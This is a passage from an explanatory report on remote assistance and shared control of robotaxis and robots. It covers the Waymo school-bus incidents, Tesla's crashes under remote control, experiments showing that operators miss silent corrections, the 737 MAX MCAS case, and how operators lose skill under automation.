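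Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since the previous September, but for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other vehicles. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault. By 17 November 2025, it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

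The January incident happened eight weeks later. The update had stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way, but it could not prevent a remote agent from telling a car that there was nothing to wait for.

In September 2026, the NTSB's page still described the investigation as open and gave no probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* had reported in January that the work could take 12 to 14 months. NHTSA has begun to doubt that the update fixed the problem. On 9 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA wants to establish what caused the later incidents.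 If wrong answers from agents caused several of them, Waymo will also have to change how its cars use those answers.

### Why the right to reject advice did not help

According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every company claimed that its automated system would ignore dangerous advice, and the Austin incident "casts doubt on this claim". Zoox did make such a broad promise. In its published letter, Tesla promises only the safety envelope. Waymo makes a narrower claim than Zoox, writing that its car can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe *paths*.

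If an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can check the suggestion against its own measurements and wait. The agent in Austin instead answered "No" to a factual question. The car could have rejected that answer, but if it sent the question because its own evidence was inconclusive, it had nothing firm to check the answer against and no obvious reason to reject it.

The car presumably still checked that it would not hit anything, and its lane was clear. But that check could not replace the rule about school buses, which requires drivers to wait even when the lane is clear because a child may run out from somewhere that neither a driver nor a sensor can see.

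The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could mean that it was some other kind of bus or that it was a school bus with its lights off. If the car had classified the vehicle as a school bus with very high confidence and had low confidence only about the lights, it should have treated the first meaning as suspect. But a single "No" did not show which meaning the agent intended. With two separate questions, the car could have compared each answer with what its cameras showed.

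A more troubling possibility is that the car in Austin had good evidence that the signals were active, but the agent's answer outweighed it. Waymo writes that its cars sometimes ask for more context as an extra safeguard, even when they could confidently proceed. This second check makes the system safer if either the software or the agent can keep the car stopped. If the agent's answer alone decides, the agent's mistakes get through even when the software is right.

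### Five crashes under remote control

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in two of Tesla's 17 reported robotaxi crashes, both with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Until May 2026, Tesla was the only operator of such vehicles that withheld the description of every crash as confidential, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla then released all 17 descriptions.

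A third crash followed in Houston that month, and two more in August. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists all five, based on Electrek's reading of the federal data.

| When and where | What the remote operator was trying to do | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Move a car that the safety monitor could not get going | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
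| January 2026, Austin | Help with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Get out of a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Pass between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Pass between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

All five speeds are below Tesla's 10 mph limit. The limit kept the impacts slow but could not stop the car from hitting the fence. The first two crashes happened even though an employee in the car had a direct view of the road.

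Apart from the hidden stump, a car's sensors should be able to detect objects like these. A safety filter like the one described earlier would have slowed the car as it approached them, whatever the operator commanded. It is not publicly known whether Tesla's cars keep any such protection on while a remote operator drives. The automated system may have stopped in the alley because the gap was smaller than its usual safety margin, in which case a filter with the same margin would have left the car stuck. That could be a reason to relax the filter, but at 1 mph the car can stop almost at once, so a filter that allowed a gap of a few centimetres could still prevent contact.

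The Houston report also shows how hard it can be to work out who was driving. Electrek (2026) quotes Tesla's filing, in which the car "entered a grassy slope" while the automated system was receiving remote support. The operator then "continued to recover the vehicle" and hit the stump. The operator was clearly in control at the end, but either the operator or the automated system could have steered the car onto the grass.

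These reports are not enough to calculate a crash rate for remote driving, because Tesla does not publish how often operators took control or how far they drove. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be alarming, while five in 5,000 would be one per thousand, most of them at very low speed.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes an order that covers only "certain crashes", so companies need not report crashes outside its terms. Tesla marked the driver as remote in the three most recent reports but not in the first two, so a search by driver type would have missed those two. They came to light only when Tesla released the descriptions.

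By September, Tesla had filed 36 reports of robotaxi crashes, so the five make up 14 per cent. That share looks high for remote driving, which Tesla says it uses only in rare cases, but those cases involve dead ends, alleys and construction sites where the software has already failed to get through. A driver behind the wheel might have scraped the dumpster too. A fair comparison would need the crash record of employees who went out to similarly stuck cars and drove them away.

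### Is giving advice a form of driving?

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its agents do not drive. The automated system steers, brakes and avoids collisions, and does not rely on a timely answer from an agent to prevent a crash. Waymo had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme, and reports that the programme's practices matched the industry's definition of remote assistance. In a public post, Waymo rejects the comparison between its agents and aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end.

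Waymo's second reply is that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests for help on their own before an agent answers. If so, the number of requests would greatly exaggerate how much the fleet depends on people, and it would be fair not to judge the fleet by that number alone. Waymo could have avoided the problem by publishing how many answers its cars used.

The requests that the software resolves without an agent are also likely to be the easy ones. Suppose that a fleet sends 1,000 requests and its software resolves 950 of them. The software will rely most heavily on agents for the other 50, because it found no answer of its own. Waymo's reply therefore shows that agents matter less often than one might think, but their answers may still matter just as much when they give them.

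Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disputes the first reply. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that a car can be "in charge" of driving while a person performs part of it. In another essay, *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he proposes a category for this work called "Decide & Approve", in which a person adds to the machine's own perception, planning or decisions. One of his examples is a remote assistant who tells a robotaxi whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus.

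Koopman's description fits the Austin case better. Driving includes seeing what is on the road as well as steering, and the agent did the seeing at the critical moment. Waymo can still call this advice, since the agent did not control the steering or the brakes. But we can learn little from that label about how much harm a wrong answer can do. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman therefore rejects any suggestion that remote assistants have no role in safety, and criticizes the companies' letters to the senator for implying it.

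The two sides also disagree about how serious the school-bus incidents are. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and do better than human drivers. He also praised the Austin school district for reducing violations by human drivers, which had exceeded 10,000 a year. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record on such violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Waymo's statement included no rate. Neither claim deserves much confidence without a count of how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

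The Austin incident also does not refute Waymo's broader safety claim. Waymo's own figure, given in its letter, is 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. But a fleet could have such a record and still handle remote advice badly, because wrong advice will rarely lead to an injury.

### How far should the car trust the answer?

Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends Waymo's design, compares a car's request for help to phoning a friend on a quiz show. The car gets information from a source that it "deems trustworthy" and remains responsible for what it does. But the car, like a contestant, also needs some way to judge how much the person helping it knows.

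The rule for overriding an operator can be adapted to this. Suppose that driving past a bus with active signals does 1,000 units of harm on average, and that waiting needlessly does 1. The car should then go only if the probability that the signals are active is below 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that agents answer this kind of question wrongly once in 100 times. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the signals are active after an agent has said "No":

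| The car's own estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 8.3 per cent | 0.09 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an agent who is right 99 times out of 100 may not be reliable enough to release the car on her own, even if the car's own evidence favors neither answer. If that evidence contradicts her answer, her answer should count for less. A second agent who agrees brings the probability below the limit in both rows. This assumes the two agents err independently, which they would not if the same poor picture misled them both.

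The car can be less careful with a "Yes". If the agent had wrongly said that the signals were active, the only harm would have been an unnecessary wait. Only answers that release a car from a protective stop need a second opinion. Agents are scarce, and sending every request to a second agent would have made the queue in the San Francisco power cut even longer.

The car can also gather more evidence itself. It could wait for the bus to fold in its stop arms or drive off, which would settle the question without an agent. If it sets off, it should keep checking the stop arms as it gets closer and stop again if they are still out. But a car can also act too soon, before a remote human has replied. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a robotaxi that alerted its operations centre to a crash, then moved off without waiting for a reply and dragged the victim, because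 it had misdiagnosed what had happened.

How much the car should rely on a person's judgment also depends on the decision. A remote operator at Tesla may be much better than the software at recognizing that the way out of a dead end is to turn left by the fence. But she is a poor judge of whether the bumper will clear the fence, because she sees it through a camera. The car could follow her route and still stop before it touches anything.

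A company needs to know how often its agents are wrong about each type of question to decide how much to trust their answers. Waymo measures the correctness of its agents' answers and reviews a sample of cases, so it may already have error rates for questions about school buses. It could also test agents on recorded scenes for which it knows the correct answer. Currently, when an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and requires retraining, which may prevent the agent's next mistake but happens after the car has acted on this one.

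## Do operators notice when they are silently corrected?

The wrong answer about the school bus was discovered because the car acted on it. If software corrects a mistake before the machine moves, the operator may never learn that she made one. In some experiments, people felt more in control when a computer silently blocked many of their commands than when it carried out all of them.

### Half the key presses did nothing

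In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015), Wen, Yamashita and Asama had 17 students steer a white dot into a small square in a corner of a screen as quickly as they could. The dot moved by itself at 124 mm a second. Pressing the left or right key turned its course by 10 degrees, and holding a key down kept it turning. The dot responded to each press after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms.

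In half of the trials, the computer carried out every press. In the other half, when the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the computer ignored presses that would have turned it away. If the target lay 30 degrees to the right of the dot's course, for example, the right key worked and the left key did nothing. Each student did 60 trials in random order, ten for each combination of delay and assistance. After each trial, they rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9. The researchers had told them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but not that a computer would help them.

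| Delay | How far the dot moved before it responded | Presses ignored in assisted trials | Felt control with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 12 mm | 31.5 per cent | No different |
| 400 ms | 50 mm | 43.5 per cent | Higher |
| 700 ms | 87 mm | 50.4 per cent | Higher |

With assistance, the students reached the target faster and felt more in control at the two longer delays. Wen and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The effect of assistance was 0.36 for felt control and 0.74 for the time taken, so assistance changed the students' performance more reliably than their sense of control. Delay had a much larger effect on felt control, at 0.84. Wen and colleagues also write that all participants reported more control with assistance, but this is hard to take literally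 because the correlation between assistance and a student's ratings averaged only 0.14 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

At the end, the researchers asked the students how often a press had seemed to have no effect, and whether they had noticed a rule behind it. Only one student had noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the target. The others may still have noticed that individual presses failed, but the instructions had given them an explanation for that, and they had no reason to suspect that the failures were helping them.

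People can also miss a change to a movement they are making with their own hand. In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998), people drew lines on a tablet while a mirror hid their hand and showed them a computer's version of the line. When the computer bent the line, they steered the other way to straighten it, without realising where their hand had gone. In a tracking task reported in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people could not tell a 20-degree rotation of their movement from no rotation, although it made their tracking worse. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. On a 10 cm reach, 20 degrees puts the hand about 3.5 cm off, enough for a gripper to miss a cup.

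### Why success feels like control

The comparator model is the older explanation of the sense of agency. When a person acts, her brain predicts what she will see and compares this with what she does see. If they match, she feels that she caused the result. On this account, ignoring students' key presses should have made them feel less in control.

Wen and colleagues propose that people also reason backwards from success. A person who is in control usually reaches her goal, so if she reaches it, she concludes that she was in control. Other evidence suggests that the feeling of control does not depend only on matching actions with results. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements because they had heard an instruction describing each movement beforehand.

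How much each of these processes contributes may depend on how reliable it is at that moment. With a delay of 100 ms, a student who presses the right key twice expects a turn of 20 degrees and sees almost at once whether it happens. With a delay of 700 ms, she may have pressed several more keys before the first turn appears, so she can no longer tell which press caused which turn, though she can still see that the dot reached the square.

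If this is right, latency should make a silent correction harder to notice. Remote drivers in the simulator study described earlier faced total delays of about 500 to 700 ms, well within the range where Wen and colleagues found the effect. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) similarly predict that a tanker's helmsman might keep feeling in control under very heavy automation because the ship responds so slowly. However, none of these studies tested professional operators on a real link, so the prediction for remote operation is extrapolated from experiments with a dot on a screen.

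The explanation also doesn't fully account for the result at 100 ms. The students should have been able to match presses with turns quite well, and nearly a third of their presses did nothing, yet they felt no less in control than without assistance. Perhaps matching matters less than the theory implies, or the failed presses were too brief for them to notice.

Wen and colleagues support their account with a statistical model in which assistance can affect felt control directly or by improving performance. The whole estimated effect came through performance. But they did not vary performance independently of assistance, and they acknowledge that they could not establish whether performance caused the change in felt control. Their first version of the model fitted the data badly. The simplified version fits perfectly, but it has so many free coefficients for so few variables that it would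 fit almost any result of this experiment, so the fit is not evidence for the model.

Delay by itself also reduced the students' sense of control. With assistance and a 400 ms delay, they performed at least about as well as they did without assistance at 100 ms, but they felt less in control. So a remote operator probably doesn't feel strongly in control to begin with, and whatever sense of control she has may depend largely on whether the task is going well.

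### How much help people accept

Ueda and colleagues increased unannounced help step by step to find the point at which people stop feeling in control. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage:

error on the screen = (1 − level of automation) × the person's real error

With 90 per cent automation, a person who was 10 cm off saw an error of only 1 cm. With full automation, the cursor followed the bar perfectly, whatever the person did with the joystick. The researchers hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial because people would otherwise have seen it start to move on its own.

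On a scale from 1 to 7, people felt significantly more in control with 33 per cent automation than with none. Their ratings at 66, 80, 85 and 90 per cent did not differ significantly from their ratings without help, so they felt about as much in control when the computer removed nine tenths of their error as when it removed none. They felt less in control with 95 per cent and with full automation. Ueda and colleagues overstate these results when they summarize them as automation enhancing the feeling of control until it exceeds 90 per cent, since only the 33 per cent level clearly enhanced it.

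Participants also rated their own performance. Their ratings rose with the level of automation and were highest when the joystick had no effect at all. But as automation increased, the cursor positions that their joystick movements alone would have produced strayed further from the bar.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people to guide a robot arm's gripper to a small can with a joystick. Software blended the direction of their command with its own, and the software's share ranged from 0 to 1. The joystick still set the speed, so the arm moved only while they were pushing it. Participants felt less in control as the software's share rose, even though the gripper took a shorter path.

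These people knew the software was helping, and the researchers asked them to compare the amount of help in pairs of attempts. Most could tell two shares apart if they differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most thought the shares were equal. An operator who is busy and does not expect help would probably notice less.

Knowing about the help does not fully explain why the results differ. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) reports that in an earlier experiment, people felt more in control with assistance even when they knew about it. A better explanation may be that reaching for a can in the same room was easy, so the help brought little extra success for people to take credit for, while they could see the arm going somewhere they had not sent it. This would also fit the robot-arm experiments described earlier,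 in which people welcomed help mainly with difficult tasks.

Which part of the task the machine takes over also seems to matter. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants had to change course to avoid another aircraft. The researchers first automated choosing a new heading, then setting it, and finally carrying it out. They measured the sense of agency indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between pressing a button and seeing the result. People usually think this interval is shorter when they feel they caused the result. The estimates grew longer as the computer did more, starting with the choice of heading. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review, similarly reports that people had a weaker sense of agency when they had fewer actions to choose from.

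*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the operator's emotional state to decide when to help. Operators controlled two robot arms by moving two matching arms by hand, while software estimated their state from video of the face, heart signals and arm movements. If the estimated probability that they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad stayed above a threshold for one second, the software took over one of the robot arms, moved it to the target object and then returned control.

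Ten people who worked without help rated their overall control at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for ten whose help was triggered by a rule about the task and 7.4 for ten whose help was triggered by estimates of their emotions. This suggests that a system can take over an arm for a while without making its operator feel less in control, but it isn't good evidence for reading emotions. The estimates matched the operators' own descriptions only 25.9 per cent of the time. Since the operators were focused for most of the task, a program that always output "focused" would probably have done better. The groups were small and the paper reports no significance test for the ratings. In the hardest task, putting test tubes into a rack, the group with emotion-triggered help completed the least, 40 per cent on average compared with 53 per cent without help, so success at that task can't explain why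 they felt the most in control.

### Steadying a hand or changing its aim

Robotic surgery has silent corrections that few people would object to. A surgeon's hand trembles slightly, roughly 8 to 12 times a second, while the movements she intends are mostly much slower. The robot can therefore remove the tremor by weakening fast movements. A simple filter might pass on this share of a movement that goes back and forth f times a second:

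share passed on = 1 ÷ √(1 + (f ÷ 3)²)

The filter keeps a slow 0.5 Hz sweep at 99 per cent of its size but reduces a 10 Hz tremor to 29 per cent, so 0.5 mm of shaking becomes about 0.14 mm. It also delays slow movements by about 50 ms. Real filters are more elaborate, but they also trade smoothness against delay.

The filter can work without information about what the surgeon is trying to do, because she does not want her hand to shake during any operation. It would hinder her only if she made a quick movement on purpose, because it would weaken that too. She knows the robot has the filter, even though nothing on the screen marks each tremor it removes.

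By contrast, when the software mistakes the blue cup for the red one and pulls the gripper across, it replaces the operator's goal with a different one. One way to tell the two kinds of correction apart is to imagine showing the operator both the movement she commanded and the movement the machine made, and asking which she meant. The surgeon would choose the steady line. The students in Tokyo would probably have chosen the assisted course, because they all wanted to reach the square. The operator reaching for the blue cup would choose the movement she commanded.

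When the system stops short of a wine glass, it serves the operator's wishes but overrides her command. She has to know it stopped because she needs to do something different next.

### The hidden command in the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a hidden automatic command that left pilots without a correct understanding of the situation. The system, MCAS, was on board, so there was no link delay. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. It then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the pilots' manual.

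In October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, pushed the nose down. The captain used the electric trim to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report. One was reliance on a single sensor. Another was the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, which made it harder for crews to respond properly. The pilots had some clues, because wheels beside their seats turn whenever the stabilizer moves. They could see and feel the effect of the command, but they did not know what was giving it or why it kept coming back. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped the automatic trim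 on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

The NTSB examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react correctly. In 2019 it found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the faulty sensor reading or the other alerts it set off. The pilots in those tests had to deal only with the moving stabilizer, while the Lion Air crew also had a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

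Arguably, the Lion Air pilots did not need to know about MCAS, only how to stop it. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault, cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely. The second accident also shows that information alone may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how to respond to such a fault. Ethiopian investigators found that the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power in March 2019 but could not trim the aircraft by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

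The redesign that the regulator approved in 2020 changed both the system and what pilots knew about it. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also practise handling an MCAS failure in a simulator.

### Should the system stay silent?

The best argument for correcting operators silently is that their attention is limited. Software that adjusts a robot arm 50 times a second makes up to 180,000 corrections an hour, and nobody could follow a report of each one. Telling a surgeon about every tremor would distract her from the patient. A message may also tempt an operator to resist a correction she would otherwise have accepted. If help makes her faster and she feels more in control, announcing it might seem to leave her worse off for no benefit.

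But the experiments with the dot and the moving bar make silent correction look safer than it is. In both, the computer had the person's exact target, so it could not help her towards the wrong one. A real assistance system has to infer the target and may get it wrong. The operator can catch that error only if she notices that the machine is not doing what she commanded, and these experiments suggest that she often misses this. If she sees a poor result, she may blame her own aim and keep repeating a command that was right.

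The operator also needs to know what she did herself in order to choose her next command. Suppose the software removes 90 per cent of her steering error, leaving 2 cm, and then stops helping because a camera fails. If she keeps steering as before, the error grows to 20 cm. Hiding the help can also affect how much she learns and whether she trusts the system for the right reasons.

An operator's feeling that she is doing well is a weak reason for not telling her about corrections, because the feeling may be mistaken. The people who rated their tracking highest were watching a cursor they did not control. If an investigator later asks such an operator whether she was steering, she may honestly give the wrong answer.

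It seems acceptable not to show the operator individual corrections when they are small, serve an aim she certainly has and would not change what she does next. Tremor filtering meets these conditions. Even then, she should know that the system exists, roughly how much it does and how to switch it off. If the software acts on a guess about her goal or blocks her command, it should show her as it happens. It is harder to decide whether to show large corrections towards a goal that the software has probably identified correctly, because that depends on how often the software is wrong and how long the operator would take to notice without a signal.

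### Ways of showing a correction

Force through the controls, as in the peg experiment, is attractive because the operator can feel it while watching the video. In Liang and colleagues' system, the operator's arm controls move with the robot when the software takes over.

These researchers also programmed on-screen messages to announce the help, but operators were watching the task video so closely that they overlooked them. The help was therefore in effect silent, and when it started without their realising it, there were minor struggles for control. The moving handles did not prevent every struggle either. In the easiest task, the two groups with help rated their mental workload at 5.9 and 6.2 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the group without it. The researchers attributed the difference to having to learn how the assistance behaved.

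Force feedback has other drawbacks for a distant operator. It moves her hand, and the software may treat that movement as intentional. Over a link with a 250 ms delay, it may push her left for a correction the robot has already finished. Her reaction reaches the robot another 250 ms later, and she and the robot can end up swinging back and forth. A brief vibration would be safer on a slow link because it moves her hand less, but it conveys less about the direction and size of the correction.

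Any added display has to show the right quantity. Collier and colleagues displayed the software's share of control as a bar and a percentage, but the same share can produce very different corrections. If the operator's and software's commands are equally strong and differ by 10 degrees, a 50 per cent share for the software changes the operator's direction by 5 degrees. If they differ by 90 degrees, the change is 45 degrees. Collier and colleagues also calculated the angle between the operator's command and the executed one, and found that large angles tended to go with low ratings of felt control. They suggest using this angle to monitor the sense of agency during a task.

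Showing the angle on an operator's screen would also be more useful than showing the share. The second line suggested earlier could show it by marking where her own command would have sent the gripper. The line should appear where she is already looking, and only when the two paths differ enough to matter. It would not show exactly what she could have done alone, because without help she would have seen the error and steered differently. A correction that avoids an obstacle should look different from one that follows a guess about her goal.

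A badly chosen signal can mislead an operator further. Nakashima and Kumada had 24 people press a key to stop a moving circle, after telling them that the computer would often stop it regardless of what they did. When the computer stopped it, people still rated their part in stopping the circle at 5.8 out of 10. The rating rose to 6.1 when the circle flashed as they pressed the key, although the flash had nothing to do with stopping, and fell when the circle flashed at random. A light can therefore make people feel slightly more in control without giving them any control. A "stop" button that lights up when pressed should make clear whether the light means that the system has received the command or that the machine is obeying it.

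In a second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave operators a dial to adjust the software's share of control at any time. Operators never touched the dial in two thirds of the 192 trials, and they changed the share noticeably in only 15.6 per cent. In just over half of the trials, the average share was at or near 50 per cent, the dial's starting position. The researchers suspect that turning the dial took too much effort during the task. Whoever chooses the starting value therefore largely decides how much help operators get.

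Luo, Zolotas and colleagues (2024), in *User-customizable Shared Control for Robot Teleoperation via Virtual Reality*, avoid this distraction by allowing changes only between attempts. Their operators wore a headset and guided a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Between attempts, a chart showed five settings, including speed and how strongly the robot avoided obstacles. One group could change the settings, a second could only look at them while the software adjusted them, and a third had no assistance. Luo and colleagues report that the first group was more precise and fluent than the others when the task changed. Comparing the first two groups helps separate the benefit of adjusting the assistance from that of seeing it, but with four people in each group, one unusually skilled person could have produced the difference.

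People may feel in control of a machine if they set it up beforehand. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), people rated how much in control they would feel with household robots at four levels of autonomy. They expected to keep much of their sense of agency with a robot they had programmed themselves, even though it then acted on its own. Whether a third party programmed or operated the robot also affected their ratings. For riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, people more strongly preferred robots that gave them control. A remote operator usually works with settings that her employer or the manufacturer chose, so she may not feel this control unless she can at least see the settings and has some say in changing them.

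## Do operators lose skill when the machine helps?

In the moving-bar experiment described earlier, people's own steering got worse as the hidden help increased, but they thought they were doing better. This does not prove that they had lost skill. They may have relaxed because the cursor looked fine, and they might have steered as well as ever once the help stopped. An operator who works with assistance for months could do badly without it for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

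An operator may lack a skill because she never learned it or because she lost it through lack of practice. If software has guided the gripper onto every cup since her first day, she has not had to find out how far the arm drifts or how the delay affects her aim.

Or she may still be skilled, but at controlling the machine with the software's corrections. In the earlier blending example, an operator had to steer 33 degrees left to get a 5-degree turn, because the software's command counted for most of the result. If she does this out of habit after the software switches off, the car turns 33 degrees.

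Operators can also adapt to assistance by doing less. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a robot arm that recognises a task from earlier occasions, repeats what worked, and returns control to the user when it is unsure. The researchers acknowledge that users may stop moving the joystick once they are confident that the arm has recognised their task. They would then do little of the steering in familiar situations and get control back mainly in unfamiliar ones.

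An employer can distinguish these cases by switching the help off for a while. Suppose an operator reached nine cups out of ten without help when she qualified, and today she reaches five. If she is back to nine after thirty more attempts, she had probably just adapted to the help. If she needs a week of retraining, she had lost the skill. If nobody tested her when she qualified, the employer may be unable to tell whether she ever had the skill.

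### Why hidden help slows learning

People learn to aim partly by seeing how far they missed. Suppose that an operator aims 10 cm to the left of the cup, and after each attempt she corrects her aim by a fifth of the error she sees:

next error = real error − 0.2 × visible error

A second operator learns in the same way, but software silently removes 80 per cent of her error. After ten attempts, they compare as follows:

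| | Error on the screen | Error without help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.1 cm | 1.1 cm |
| Software removes 80 per cent | 1.3 cm | 6.6 cm |

With the machine's help, the two operators look almost equally good on the screen, but without it the second misses by six times as much. She has learned slowly because she has had little error to learn from. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of credit, in which a student attributes a good result to her own incorrect command.

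In this simple model, correcting an error harms learning only because it hides the error from the operator. The second operator could in principle learn as fast as the first if the screen marked where her own command would have sent the gripper. Experiments would need to test whether people learn as well from a marked error as from a real one.

Motor-learning researchers studied a physical version of this problem long before shared autonomy existed. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in 1984 to explain the effects of feedback, and others extended it to devices that guide a learner's hand. According to the hypothesis, guidance improves performance during practice, but people come to depend on it and do worse when it is gone. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues reported one of the exceptions in 2010. In their study, young people learned to steer a simulated vehicle with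 a robotic wheel that guided them only as much as they needed. A week later, they steered better than people who had practised without guidance.

These experiments apply only partly to remote operation. Their participants could feel the device moving their hands, which gave them some information about the right movement. A remote operator whose joystick stays still doesn't get this information or see her own error, so there is, if anything, more reason to expect poor learning.

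But operators do not always learn more by making more errors. A beginner who crashes at the first bend never gets to practise the second, and she may not know which of her movements caused the crash. Some help can keep her in situations she can learn from.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained, mainly with reference to industrial process plants, why even experienced operators might be unable to take over from a machine when needed. She argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate their role, but still leave them the tasks that cannot yet be automated. These may be the hardest tasks, and automation has removed the easier work on which the operators would have practised.

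An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so Bainbridge warns that an expert who has spent a long time only watching the automation may perform like a beginner. When she does take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs above-average skill at a time when hers is likely to be below average. She may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy adjustment.

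Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They build a working understanding of a plant by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

Automation can also hide a small fault. If a joint of the robot arm slips a little more each week and the software compensates, the gripper keeps landing on the cup. The operator finds out when the software can no longer compensate, and by then the arm behaves in a way she has never felt.

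Tesla's remote driving fits Bainbridge's argument closely. Its operators take direct control only as a last resort, in places such as dead ends and narrow alleys, so the job gives them no practice on easy roads. As of February 2026, nobody at Waymo had used the tool for moving a car onto the shoulder except in training, so any skill with it came entirely from training.

Bainbridge acknowledges that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of experience in her normal work. Similarly, an agent who answers requests from robotaxis all day presumably stays good at handling the common ones. As the software improves, though, she will get fewer requests and less practice. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

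Her argument depends on operators having their hands off the controls for long periods. Operators in shared control move a joystick all day, which may preserve some of their skill. But they may believe they are practising when the software is correcting most of their errors.

### Assistance designed to teach

Most shared-control software is designed only to produce good results while it is helping. In 2020, Bragg and Brunskill proposed a method that also lets the user learn. According to Srivastava and colleagues, who programmed a version for comparison, the software scores the student's command and the expert's. It allows the student's command if it is only slightly worse. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software may replace the student's command, and is more likely to do so the larger the difference.

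If the threshold is 5 points, a command that is 2 points worse goes through, and the student sees what it does. One that is 8 points worse might be replaced 80 per cent of the time, so she still experiences one in five mistakes of that size. This is useful in a simulator, but letting mistakes through at random would be dangerous when the car is next to a cyclist. The method also needs accurate scores for every command, and it assumes that the student learns by the same trial and error as the software, but people may not learn that way.

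Srivastava and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption. Their method, Proximal State Nudging (PSN), steers the student towards situations where she is likely to learn, then helps her less there. It follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can do with help but cannot yet do alone.

The software first estimates how much each situation can teach:

learnability = expected result with help − expected result without help

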